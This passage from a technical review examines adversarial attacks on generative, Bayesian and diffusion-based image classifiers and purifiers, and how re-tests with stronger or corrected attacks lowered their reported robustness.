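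They wanted adversarial examples that worked reliably, so they compared the four terms across classes. Only the cross-entropy term mattered, because the others hardly differed between classes. They then ran standard PGD on that term alone, averaging over 100 codes instead of ten. This averaging is a form of expectation over transformation. Accuracy fell below 5% on MNIST, at a perturbation limit of 0.3, and on CIFAR-10, at 8/255.

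This result helps to explain why GBZ was vulnerable despite the off-manifold argument, which holds that a picture of a cat should be hard to reconstruct as a dog. The GBZ encoder receives the class as an input, and the re-test suggests that it produces codes that reconstruct the picture about equally well for every class. The label then depends on a small network that predicts it from the code, much as in a discriminative classifier.

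The detector caught only 20% of the altered pictures on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though the attack ignored it. Tramèr and colleagues first tried to evade the detector by minimising its divergence directly, but this was slow and did not work. For CIFAR-10 they then changed the attacked picture until its VGG16 features matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The classifier and the detector take only those features as input, so both treated the altered picture like the ordinary one, and the attack fooled them together every time.

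On MNIST, each altered digit fooled both the classifier and the detector in about 90% of runs. A second test used fixed random numbers to draw the codes, to check whether randomness had caused the remaining failures. Fixing them did not affect the classifier's accuracy, and the attack then succeeded every time.

The designers' adaptive attack had the same goal, but it added a detection penalty to an objective that was already hard to optimise. The re-test worked because it attacked only the part of the defence that determined the answer.

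### Bottleneck and β-variational classifiers

If the label depends mainly on the code, restricting the code might make the classifier more robust. A variational information bottleneck does this. It is a discriminative classifier that turns each picture x into a random code z, predicts the label from z, and minimises

E[ −log q(y|z) ] + β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second penalises codes that depend strongly on the picture, and β sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty is meant to make the code keep what identifies the class and drop the fine detail that an attacker manipulates.

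DBX, one of the discriminative models that Li and colleagues compared with their generative ones, has this structure. It was relatively robust to FGSM on both MNIST and CIFAR-binary, which agrees with early tests by the inventors of the bottleneck method. Codes with fewer dimensions also made it more robust. On MNIST, MIM had to change images more to fool DBX than to fool any other model, but DBX was not robust to MIM on CIFAR-binary.

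They considered gradient masking unlikely on MNIST because MIM succeeded every time at a perturbation limit of 0.9. This is weak evidence, since an attacker allowed to make changes that large can erase the digit. Success at 0.9 also does not show that MIM finds the adversarial examples that exist at 0.3.

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) re-examines information bottleneck classifiers with a range of white-box l-infinity attacks. It concludes that a bottleneck alone is not a strong defence and that gradient masking probably inflated earlier results.

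Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack*, tested a related model that adds a decoder to reconstruct the picture from the code. Training pushes the information in the code towards a chosen capacity C, rather than simply penalising it. They attacked versions with different values of C, using 40 steps of PGD, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing pictures in the same format. Robustness did not depend consistently on C, so the advantage that Li and colleagues saw with small codes did not appear in this model.

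Maggipinto and colleagues also added a penalty meant to make the classifier ignore irrelevant parts of the code. On MNIST, the best of these models classified 94% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 13.6% under attack at a limit of 0.075 and 4.7% at 0.3. The designers of most defences in this area reported success, but Maggipinto and colleagues concluded from their own tests that the model was no more robust.

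They had better results with detection. When an attack makes the classifier mistake a 0 for a 6, the decoder tends to draw a 6 as well, so the reconstruction no longer resembles the input. A simple detector based on the reconstruction error was about 98% accurate on MNIST, and between 71% and 85% accurate on Fashion-MNIST with the same penalty strength. However, they both trained and tested the detector on PGD examples, and the attacker did not try to keep the reconstruction error low. The detector that failed in the Deep Bayes re-test had also looked effective before anyone designed an attack to avoid it.

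### Bayesian neural networks: reported and corrected results

Carbone and colleagues tested whether the cancelling gradients in their theorem protected real Bayesian networks. They trained some networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and others with variational inference, then attacked 500 images from each data set with an l-infinity limit of 0.1. They averaged each gradient over 250 sampled networks and ran PGD for 15 steps. For comparison, they also randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 0.1.

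| Data and training method | Accuracy, random changes | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished, as the theorem predicts. But the result also shows that PGD was a poor measure of robustness here. The random changes were subject to the same limit as the gradient attacks, so the first network's robust accuracy could not be much above 85%, even though its accuracy under PGD was 97.0%. Carbone and colleagues listed attacks that do not use gradients for future work.

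Feng and colleagues found three errors in the published attack code. Two were the numerical overflow and the averaging of separate losses described earlier. The third was a double softmax. The networks already used the softmax function to convert scores into probabilities, but the attack code treated those probabilities as scores and applied the function again.

The double softmax flattens the probabilities. Suppose a network is certain that a digit is a 3, so its output is 1 for that class and 0 for the other nine. A second softmax gives the 3 a probability of only e / (e + 9), or about 23%, and the loss is 1.46. If the attack makes the network equally certain of a wrong answer, the loss rises only to 2.46. With a single softmax, as is correct, the loss would grow without limit.

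To repair the attack, they removed the extra softmax, attacked the average prediction and divided the scores by 100 while computing gradients. They then tested the altered pictures on the original, unscaled networks, using 40 steps of PGD on MNIST:

| Training method | Unaltered | FGSM, reported | FGSM, re-test | PGD, reported | PGD, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
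| Variational inference | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The corrections do not account for the whole drop, because the limit also changed, from 0.1 in the tests by Carbone and colleagues to 0.3 in the re-test, according to the appendix by Feng and colleagues. The table therefore shows that these networks are not robust at 0.3, but not how robust they are at 0.1.

Fashion-MNIST gives a fairer comparison, because both groups used a limit of 0.1. In the original tests, accuracy under PGD was 82.6% and 91.6%. Feng and colleagues trained new Bayesian networks with the same two general methods, and accuracy under PGD was 6.73% and 5.50%. The comparison is still not exact, because these networks had a different architecture. Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and the wrong average in the code for a later method of training robust Bayesian networks, developed by a team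 that included three of the original authors. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.1, those errors alone raised the apparent robust accuracy of a network trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from about 6% to 40%.

### Bayesian and ordinary networks compared

A weak Bayesian network might still be more robust than an ordinary one. Feng and colleagues compared four kinds of Bayesian network with ordinary networks of the same architecture under 40 steps of PGD:

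| Type of network | MNIST, limit 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, limit 0.1 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.57% | 6.73% | not tested |
| Dropout | 0.52% | 5.37% | 4.23% |
| Variational inference over weights | 0.64% | 5.50% | 5.25% |
| Variational inference over functions | 0.60% | 5.45% | 5.18% |
| Ordinary network | 1.10% | 8.02% | 4.74% |

Dropout approximates a Bayesian network with little computation by switching off a random selection of neurons for each prediction. The function-based method fits a distribution to the network's outputs instead of its weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the closest of the four methods to exact Bayesian inference, but it is too slow for the larger CIFAR-10 networks. Its poor results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST suggest that crude approximations are not the only reason Bayesian networks fail under attack.

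FGSM alone would have made the function-based method look more robust than the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the function-based method kept 43.85% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 23.95% for the ordinary network, but PGD reduced both to about 5%.

PGD defeats nearly every network at these limits, so an advantage against smaller changes might not show in the table. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at a range of lower limits. Robust accuracy varied considerably with the random seed and training settings, but the Bayesian networks had no marked advantage.

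They do not contest the vanishing-gradient theorem, which concerns only the gradient at real pictures under ideal conditions.

They also re-tested a training penalty that another group had designed to make Bayesian networks more robust. The original code attacked one randomly chosen network instead of the average prediction. It also set the PGD step size to at least 10,000, for pixel values between 0 and 1, so every step jumped to a corner of the allowed set. With pixel changes limited to 0.16, accuracy under PGD was only 11.38% in the original setting and fell to 4.22% after the corrections.

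### Detecting attacks by a network's uncertainty

Bayesian neural networks might also help detect attacks. If the sampled networks disagree about an altered picture, or their average prediction is spread over several classes, the program can refuse to answer. Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal reported in 2018 that such uncertainty helped detect attacks on a network that classified pictures of cats and dogs.

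Feng and colleagues found errors in that test too. Noisy comparison images had pixel values from 0 to 255, but the code capped them at 1, which erased most of their content. The network's normalisation layers also used statistics from whole batches of images, so the detector may have been able to tell a batch of altered images from a batch of ordinary ones. After they corrected these errors and a double softmax, detection was no better than chance.

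They then tested their own Bayesian networks on an equal mix of ordinary and altered pictures. The program rejected the most uncertain pictures first, and they averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%. Their strongest attack first fooled the classifier and then lowered its uncertainty.

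On CIFAR-10, all three types of Bayesian network scored about 20%, so the program mostly rejected ordinary pictures and kept the altered ones. Even the plain PGD attack, which ignores uncertainty, had nearly the same effect. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was an exception on MNIST, where it scored 60.16%, somewhat better than chance, but it scored 41.30% on Fashion-MNIST.

### Analysis by synthesis (ABS)

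ABS has a separate autoencoder for each digit, so the reconstruction error determines the class. Schott and colleagues attacked it with a much wider range of methods than the designers of the other defences had used. The search for the best code prevents an attacker from computing gradients in the usual way, so Schott and colleagues estimated them by changing pixels slightly and observing the scores. They also used attacks that need only the predicted label, and designed one specifically for ABS that repeatedly moves the picture 1% of the way towards the best reconstruction from the most likely wrong class's autoencoder.

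A digit counted as correct only if it was still classified correctly under every attack of the given type. The limits on perturbation size were 1.5 for l2, 0.3 for l-infinity and 12 pixels for l0. Binary ABS is a variant of ABS that turns each pixel black or white before classification.

| MNIST classifier | Unaltered | l2 | l-infinity | l0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
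| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |
| Mądry and colleagues (trained on l-infinity attacks) | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network with black-and-white pixels | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |

The network of Mądry and colleagues resists the attacks it was trained on but does worse than an ordinary network against l0 attacks. ABS was not trained on any attack, yet its robustness is also uneven. Its lowest score is 8%, compared with 22% for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Binary ABS has the highest minimum score, 39%.

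Much of ABS's weakness comes from the size of the allowed changes. Its scores depend on l2 distance, and changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves an image an l2 distance of 8.4, more than five times the l2 limit in the table. An l-infinity attacker can therefore move a digit much further from its correct reconstruction than an l2 attacker can.

Converting images to black and white removes most of that freedom, because a black pixel that rises to 0.3 still counts as black. The ordinary network gains 64 percentage points from the same step, so the generative model is not the main reason for Binary ABS's good l-infinity result. The conversion also depends on nearly all pixels being close to black or white to begin with, as they are in MNIST.

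Converting pixels to black or white probably also explains why Binary ABS does so much worse than ABS under l2 attack. A black pixel becomes white once it reaches 0.5. An attacker with an l2 limit of 1.5 can raise nine pixels that far, and conversion then doubles the l2 change to 3. The generative model itself makes more difference under l2 and l0 attack, where ABS scores 80% and 78%, compared with 8% and 19% for the ordinary network.

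The choice of limit also affects the ranking. Mądry and colleagues trained their network for a limit of 0.3, and at that limit it beats Binary ABS by 11 points under l-infinity attack. But half of its digits fail at changes of 0.34 or less, while the figure for Binary ABS is 0.44. At a limit of 0.35, Binary ABS would therefore be clearly ahead.

Some of these scores depend heavily on a single attack. The Boundary Attack starts from a picture that the classifier misclassifies and moves it towards the original, using only the predicted labels. It cut the l2 accuracy of the adversarially trained network to 37%, while no other single attack got below 71%.

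The same could be true of ABS. No single l2 attack reduced its accuracy below 83%, and the attack designed for it left it at 85%, so knowing its structure did not help much. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of usable gradients may give ABS an unfair advantage, and released the model for others to test.

Later work has not always taken up that invitation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares ABS with networks trained on several kinds of attack, but copies the ABS figures from the original paper and treats them as upper bounds. Tramèr and colleagues attack Deep Bayes, but leave testing whether the same attacks work on ABS as an exercise for the reader.

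A stronger attack could still lower the ABS scores considerably, because the median l2 change needed to fool ABS was 2.3 in its designers' tests, while the average guaranteed radius is 0.690. But if the search for reconstructions is as reliable as its designers believe, no attack can succeed within the guaranteed radius. Neither Deep Bayes nor the Bayesian networks had this protection.

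## Attack tests of diffusion classifiers and purifiers

ABS did well on handwritten digits but poorly on CIFAR-10. Diffusion models describe colour photographs much better, and researchers have built two kinds of defence on them. A purifier uses a diffusion model to clean a picture before passing it to an ordinary classifier. A diffusion classifier uses the diffusion model itself to choose the class. Both kinds have reached high robust accuracy in their designers' tests, but computing gradients through these defences is difficult, so a high score may only mean that the attack was weak.

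### How the defences work

The best-known purifier is DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It starts by adding random noise ε to the picture:

x_t = √α_t · x + σ_t · ε

where α_t and σ_t set the proportions of picture and noise. The noise should drown out the attacker's much smaller change. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, about 100 on CIFAR-10, and an ordinary network classifies the result. The amount of noise is a compromise. *ADBM* (2024) reports that more noise made DiffPure more robust but less accurate on unaltered pictures.

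If the diffusion model is perfect, the probability that purifying x produces the picture x̂ is proportional to

p(x̂) · exp( −α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α)) )

where p(x̂) is the probability density of x̂ among natural pictures and α is the value of α_t at the chosen noise level. The purifier therefore favours pictures that are both realistic and close to its input. According to the off-manifold argument, it should replace an adversarial example with a nearby realistic picture, usually of the original class.

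Chen and colleagues combine a different form of purification with their diffusion classifier, and call the result the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC). It works in two stages:

1. **Likelihood maximisation.** RDC adjusts the picture so that the diffusion model, without a class label, predicts added noise more accurately. This raises the variational bound on the picture's likelihood. RDC takes five steps, each at one random noise level, and moves no pixel value by more than 8/255 in total.
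2. **Classification.** The diffusion classifier then labels the adjusted picture.

A standard diffusion model runs separately for each class. Chen and colleagues trained a version that handles all ten classes at once, which cut the time per picture from 9.86 to 1.43 seconds. An ordinary network takes 0.01 seconds. Under l-infinity attack, the faster RDC scored 75.67% and the slower one 80.07%. Their main results are for the faster version.

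### Why attacks are expensive

Software normally computes a gradient by storing the intermediate values of every layer and working backwards through them. DiffPure runs a large network about 100 times in a row, which produces far too many values to store. In an example from *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), tracking five denoising steps of a 2 GB model takes up to 25 GB of memory. Checkpointing avoids this by storing only the picture after each step and recomputing the intermediate values one step at a time on the way back.

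Randomness adds to the cost, because expectation over transformation needs another pass through the whole purifier for every noise draw.

RDC also requires second derivatives. Leaving out some rescaling, one step of likelihood maximisation turns x into

x̂ = x − γ∇ℓ(x)

where ℓ is the noise-prediction error and γ is the step size. To attack through this step, one needs to know how x̂ changes with x, which is

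I − γH

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ. This took so much memory that Chen and colleagues could compute exact gradients only for a reduced RDC with one step instead of five.

### Approximate gradients with BPDA

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which avoids differentiating the difficult part of a defence. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient. For a purifier φ, the substitute is usually the identity function, so the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the purified picture φ(x) and uses it as if it were the gradient at x.

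BPDA works if changing the input changes the purifier's output in about the same way. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that smoothing filters and JPEG compression nearly meet this condition. Diffusion purifiers change the structure of even unaltered images, which makes BPDA much less effective against them.

A small example shows how BPDA can point the wrong way. Suppose a picture has two pixel values, a and b, and the classifier's score for the true class is a + 3b. The purifier keeps a but replaces b with b − 0.5a. The score after purification is then

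a + 3(b − 0.5a) = −0.5a + 3b

BPDA uses the gradient of a + 3b, so the attacker lowers a to reduce the score. This actually raises the score.

A closer imitation of the purifier would help, but it takes a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025), which mainly concerns attacks on compression-based purifiers, trained a network to imitate a diffusion purifier for use in BPDA. That experiment took about 2,000 GPU hours and covered 100 images.

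### The reported results for RDC

Chen and colleagues tested RDC on 512 random CIFAR-10 images. For the l-infinity and l2 tests they used AutoAttack, with BPDA to approximate gradients through the likelihood maximisation step. The third test used StAdv, which moves pixels along a smooth flow field. RDC was not trained on any of these attacks. The comparison includes two earlier generative classifiers, SBGC and JEM. JEM assigns a joint score to each image-label pair.

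| Classifier | Unaltered | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | StAdv | Average of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% | 82.38% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% | 68.81% |
| Likelihood maximisation, then an ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% | 78.06% |
| DiffPure | 90.97% | 44.53% | 72.65% | 12.89% | 43.35% |
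| Network trained on l-infinity attacks | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% | 47.85% |
| SBGC | 95.04% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.05% | 11.54% |

The averages overstate accuracy against an attacker who can choose among the attacks. The network trained on l-infinity attacks averages 47.85%, but such an attacker would use StAdv, reducing its accuracy to at most 2.93%. RDC's accuracy would likewise be at most 75.67%, and could be lower because the attacks may succeed on different pictures. RDC gets about 10% of pictures wrong without any attack, and these count as failures in every column. If the remaining failures never overlapped, accuracy against an attacker who tried all three attacks would be about 67%.

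RDC's lead of 4.77 points over the trained network under l-infinity attack is modest, since the choice of the 512 test pictures alone gives each score a standard deviation of about two points. RDC also came first in two smaller l-infinity tests. On 128 pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it scored 53.12%, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network. On 256 ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes, the scores were 58.40% and 56.64%.

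### How strong were the attacks on RDC?

The StAdv scores need particular caution. The diffusion classifier alone scored 93.55% both with and without the attack, so StAdv apparently had no effect on it. RDC lost only 0.40 points. The same attack was very effective against the adversarially trained network and DiffPure. Spatial changes might have little effect on how well a diffusion model predicts noise for each class, but the attack may also have failed to find adversarial examples that exist. The l-infinity attack cut the diffusion classifier's accuracy to 35.94%, so the classifier isn't hard to fool in general. One check would be to loosen StAdv's limit on distortion until people could no longer recognise the pictures. If accuracy stayed at 93.55%, the attack would clearly be faulty.

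The main question about the l-infinity result is whether BPDA approximated the gradients well enough for a strong attack. Chen and colleagues compared it with exact gradients on the one-step version of RDC. Robust accuracy was 69.92% with BPDA and 69.53% with exact gradients, so the approximation made almost no difference for this version. They also retrained the diffusion model with an ordinary classification loss. This classifier was 82.48% accurate on unaltered pictures but had no robustness, which shows that their attacks can break at least one classifier with this architecture.

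Two further adaptive attacks add little support. One tried to create adversarial examples that already had a high likelihood, so that likelihood maximisation would leave them unchanged. RDC scored 77.54%, higher than under BPDA. The other imitated the class scores of an ordinary picture from another class, a method that Tramèr and colleagues had used successfully on other defences. It failed against RDC, which scored 90.04%, slightly more than on unaltered pictures.

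A partial re-test gives more reason for doubt. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) attacked likelihood maximisation followed by an ordinary network. They computed gradients through the purifier by multiplying a vector by the second-derivative matrix without storing the whole matrix. Averaged over ten runs per picture, robust accuracy was 55.27% under BPDA but 17.99% under PGD with these gradients, so BPDA had overstated the robustness of this combination by 37 points. The good agreement on the one-step RDC does not rule out a similar error with five steps.

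Chen and colleagues had already seen the score with an ordinary network drop from 71.68% to 2.34% when each step of likelihood maximisation averaged over all noise levels instead of drawing one at random. They argue that the random levels smooth out weak points, and say they allowed for randomness by averaging over 100 draws. The later result of 17.99% suggests that much of the 71.68% came from the weak attack. The complete RDC depends less on this choice, since a slower version with averaging still scored 73.24%, though again under BPDA.

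Wang and colleagues suspect that most of RDC's robustness comes from its diffusion classifier, which they did not attack. No one appears to have published an independent re-test of the complete RDC. The best-supported l-infinity figure is therefore the one-step version's 69.53%, about the same as the trained network's 70.90%. That would still be a notable result for a classifier that never saw an adversarial example in training.

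### DiffPure's falling score

DiffPure has had much more scrutiny than RDC. Its designers claimed 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255. Later studies tested it at the same limit with the same type of classifier:

| Test | One run, or average over runs | Worst of ten runs | Majority vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's designers | 71.29% | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 44.53% | – | – |
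| Wang and colleagues | 42.54% | 22.66% | – |
| *DiffBreak* | 35.16% | 17.19% | 39.45% |

The designers had computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards through the denoising process. The method is exact in theory, but numerical errors build up in practice. Chen and colleagues replaced it with checkpointing, ran 200 steps of PGD with a larger step size and averaged over ten noise draws. This lowered the score to 44.53%. The l2 result fell less, from 80.60% to 75.59%.

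Other groups got similar l-infinity results. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) proposed computing gradients through a denoising process with fewer, larger steps, and reached 48.28%. *DiffAttack* (2023) added losses at intermediate denoising steps and reached 46.88%. *ADBM* reports 45.83% with full gradients.

Wang and colleagues gave a new reason why attacks on DiffPure might be too weak. Suppose half of the purified copies of a picture become vulnerable when a certain pixel gets brighter, and the other half when it gets darker. The average gradient for that pixel is then close to zero, much as in the vanishing-gradient theorem for Bayesian networks. Their attack, DiffHammer, estimates which copies share a weakness and gives them more weight. It reduced average accuracy to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% for their version of PGD with ordinary averaging.

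They also considered an attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly, for example to log in to an account. The worst-of-ten figure counts a picture as correct only if the defence classifies it correctly in all ten runs. A picture that the defence misclassifies in 20% of runs counts as 80% correct in the average score, but has only an 11% chance of being classified correctly all ten times. Randomness accounts for part of the drop on this measure, because even without an attack, accuracy fell from 90.98% on average to 76.56% in the worst of ten.

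Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, traced part of the remaining robustness to errors in the attack code. When earlier programs recomputed the denoising steps, rounding could make them use slightly different noise levels from the original run. These differences accumulated, and at DiffPure's usual setting the error was as large as the gradient. DiffHammer's code also wrongly applied gradients meant for large denoising steps to pictures that came from small ones.

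With corrected gradients, DiffHammer's weighting made little difference to majority-vote accuracy. DiffPure scored 38.28% with the weighting and 39.45% under the standard attack, a difference of three pictures out of 256. Against GDMP, a purifier that uses the original picture to guide denoising, the weighting did worse than the standard attack. It may still help an attacker who needs only one success, because DiffPure's worst-of-ten accuracy was 10.16% with it and 17.19% without.

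Kassis and colleagues recommend a majority vote as a better way to use a purifier. The program purifies several copies of the picture, classifies each one and returns the most common label. With 128 copies, DiffPure scored 47.72%, but purification took about 27 seconds per picture instead of five. Against BPDA, a vote over ten copies would have scored 72.27%, close to the designers' original claim for a single run.

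Missing gradients had an even larger effect on MimicDiffusion. This purifier generates a picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so the attacker's gradient depends entirely on second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. Its designers reported robust accuracy of 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing derivatives, accuracy fell to 25.78% when judged by a majority vote of 128 copies and to 2.73% when judged by the worst of the 128.

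### What survives purification

Researchers disagree about why purification fails. Chen and colleagues observed that their attacks could not make the diffusion model produce a picture of another class, but some of the attacker's change remained, so they blame the ordinary classifier behind the purifier. In one test, replacing that classifier with a diffusion classifier raised DiffPure's score from 53.52% to 69.92%. The attack used was not the strongest available, since they had lowered DiffPure's score to 44.53% in another test.

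Kassis and colleagues blame the diffusion model, arguing that an attacker who follows exact gradients through the purifier steers its output towards images that the classifier gets wrong. They prove that averaging exact gradients over enough runs gives the gradient of the probability of misclassification. They don't prove that following this gradient will lead to a successful attack, so their argument depends on their experiments.

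The two accounts are partly compatible, because the attacker can choose a change that survives purification without altering the visible class. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also concludes that purifiers rarely restore the original picture and usually weaken or redirect the change instead.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gives the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier will use, and concludes that purifiers mostly avoid attacks through randomness rather than by removing the perturbation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that robust accuracy drops to 16.8% in this setting. A real attacker would not normally know the random numbers, so this figure is better evidence of how the purifier works than of how well it protects a classifier in use.

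Purification can weaken a robust classifier. Wang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network that had 60.0% robust accuracy on its own. Average accuracy fell to between 51.75% and 53.65%, depending on the attack, and worst-of-ten accuracy was about 35%. With another adversarially trained network, the average fell from 53.1% to about 50%.

### A low-frequency attack

Most norm-bounded attacks change each pixel separately, which creates fine patterns that the purifier's noise can hide. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that makes smoother changes across groups of neighbouring pixels. It passes the picture through a series of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with separate weights learned for every pixel. Instead of limiting a norm, the attack keeps LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to a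 person, at or below 0.05.

When DiffPure used a majority vote over 128 copies, this attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.13%, compared with 47.72% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, accuracy was 0% with all three classifiers tested. Using an adversarially trained network behind DiffPure did not help, as accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.78%. The attack is not restricted to the 8/255 limit, so these results do not contradict the norm-bounded ones. They show how much accuracy a defence that was not trained on any attack can lose when the threat model changes.

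*TARO* (2026) proposes a new purifier and tests it against the same attack. A one-step denoiser and DiffPure with a newer diffusion model both fell to 0%. The paper reports that TARO remained substantially more robust, both under direct attack and against adversarial examples transferred from DiffPure. The transfer test is weaker because its examples were not designed against TARO. The direct result still needs an independent check, as DiffPure's first results did.

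### Newer purifiers

Most other recent purifiers have been tested against adaptive attacks, but these attacks often use approximate gradients. *NADD* (2026) averages its attacks over 20 noise draws and computes gradients through a shortened denoising process, which it describes as the most precise approximation available. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) uses the same approximation. This approximation is much better than BPDA, but Kassis and colleagues found that it still overstated DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy by about four points. The frequency-based purifier also keeps part of the input's frequency spectrum, so the low-frequency attack is an especially relevant test for it.

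*PurSAMERE* (2026) removes randomness from purification, so an attacker who knows the program can predict its output exactly. The paper tests the defence with BPDA, using the same random numbers in the attack and the defence, and runs up to 200 steps because the gradient is only approximate. Extra steps help if the gradient is roughly right, but in the two-pixel example above they would only push *a* further in the wrong direction.

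Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, use a model that hides patches of a picture and reconstructs them from the visible ones. They found that adversarial changes make this model rely on the wrong patches, so their purifier adjusts the picture to restore the relations between patches. They report the best results to date on four data sets under adaptive attacks. Because the purifier optimises the picture, a full attack may need second derivatives, as with RDC.

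Compression is a simpler way to purify a picture. A lossy method such as JPEG discards fine detail, including some of the attacker's change. BPDA works fairly well against JPEG, so an adaptive test takes little compute. *Keep It Real*, which also studies compression, attacked a weakened diffusion purifier with only nine steps, which made it practical to compute exact gradients. Of 64 pictures that the defence had classified correctly, 14.1% were still classified correctly after 100 rounds of attack in the worst case. Even with so few steps, the attack took two days on two large GPUs.

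An attack can miss adversarial examples even when its gradients are exact. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents read, using exact gradients through every denoising step. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered accuracy by a further 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for another. With the limit on each pixel's change raised to 128/255, accuracy on ten pages was still 30% and 35%. A change that large can turn every page into the same grey rectangle, so the attack was still missing adversarial examples unless an agent can make the right choice from a blank page about a third of the time.

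### Newer diffusion-based and autoregressive classifiers

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) builds a classifier from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. The classifier compares how well the model predicts noise when the text names each class. Further training pushes the model to favour the correct text. The paper reports excellent robustness under white-box attacks and AutoAttack. Because the classifier draws random noise, an attack designed for it would be more informative than AutoAttack.

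Autoregressive generative classifiers calculate an image's likelihood piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* uses such a model to reduce the computation that generative classification needs. Showing that it is robust would require adaptive attacks like those that exposed the weaknesses in Deep Bayes, since its speed and explanations are not evidence of this.

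*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) presents a method that needs less computation. It feeds a noisy image into a diffusion model, takes the internal features from one part of the network and trains a classifier on them. The paper reports good robustness without adversarial training at this last stage. Because there is no long denoising chain, an attacker can apply PGD directly to the whole classifier. The threat model covers only l2 and l-infinity changes, so it is unclear how well the features would resist StAdv or the low-frequency attack.

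## Experiments that train against one attack and test on others

Transfer experiments isolate the effect of the training attack. The experimenter trains the same network on the same pictures several times, changing only the training attack, and then tests every copy against every attack. Comparing a purifier with an adversarially trained network cannot isolate this effect, because the two differ in architecture and the compute they need to run as well as in training.

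Researchers call an attack "unseen" if it differs from the training attack in strength, norm or kind of change. For example, a network trained at an l-infinity limit of 8/255 might be tested at 12/255, under a different norm, or on pictures that have been bent or had their colours shifted. It matters which of these an experiment tested, because a network that copes with a somewhat larger l-infinity limit can still fail on bent pictures.

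### The design of a transfer grid

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 image classifiers on 100 of ImageNet's classes. They used five types of attack. Three limit the l-infinity, l2 or l1 norm of the change to the image, where the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The JPEG attack alters the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression stores, and limits the largest change to any one of them. The elastic attack, which resembles StAdv, moves pixels along a smoothed flow field. They used each type at six or seven strengths, for a total of 32 attacks. Each row of the results grid is a trained network, and each column is a test attack.

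The grid is informative only if the attacks are matched in strength. A limit of 8 on brightness changes is not comparable to a limit of 8 on a flow field, and a network could seem to resist elastic attacks only because the experimenter chose weak ones. Kang and colleagues therefore set a range for each type of attack. At the bottom of the range, a network trained on the attack should be about as accurate as an ordinary network. At the top, the attack should greatly reduce the accuracy even of networks trained against it, or alter images enough to confuse people. When they deliberately used uneven ranges that broke these rules, the l1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were.

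Most attacks ran for 10 steps in training and 50 in testing, while the elastic attack ran for 30 in training and 100 in testing. Kang and colleagues were not confident that even 100 steps found the worst elastic change, so models may be less robust to elastic attacks than they appear.

### Which robustness transfers

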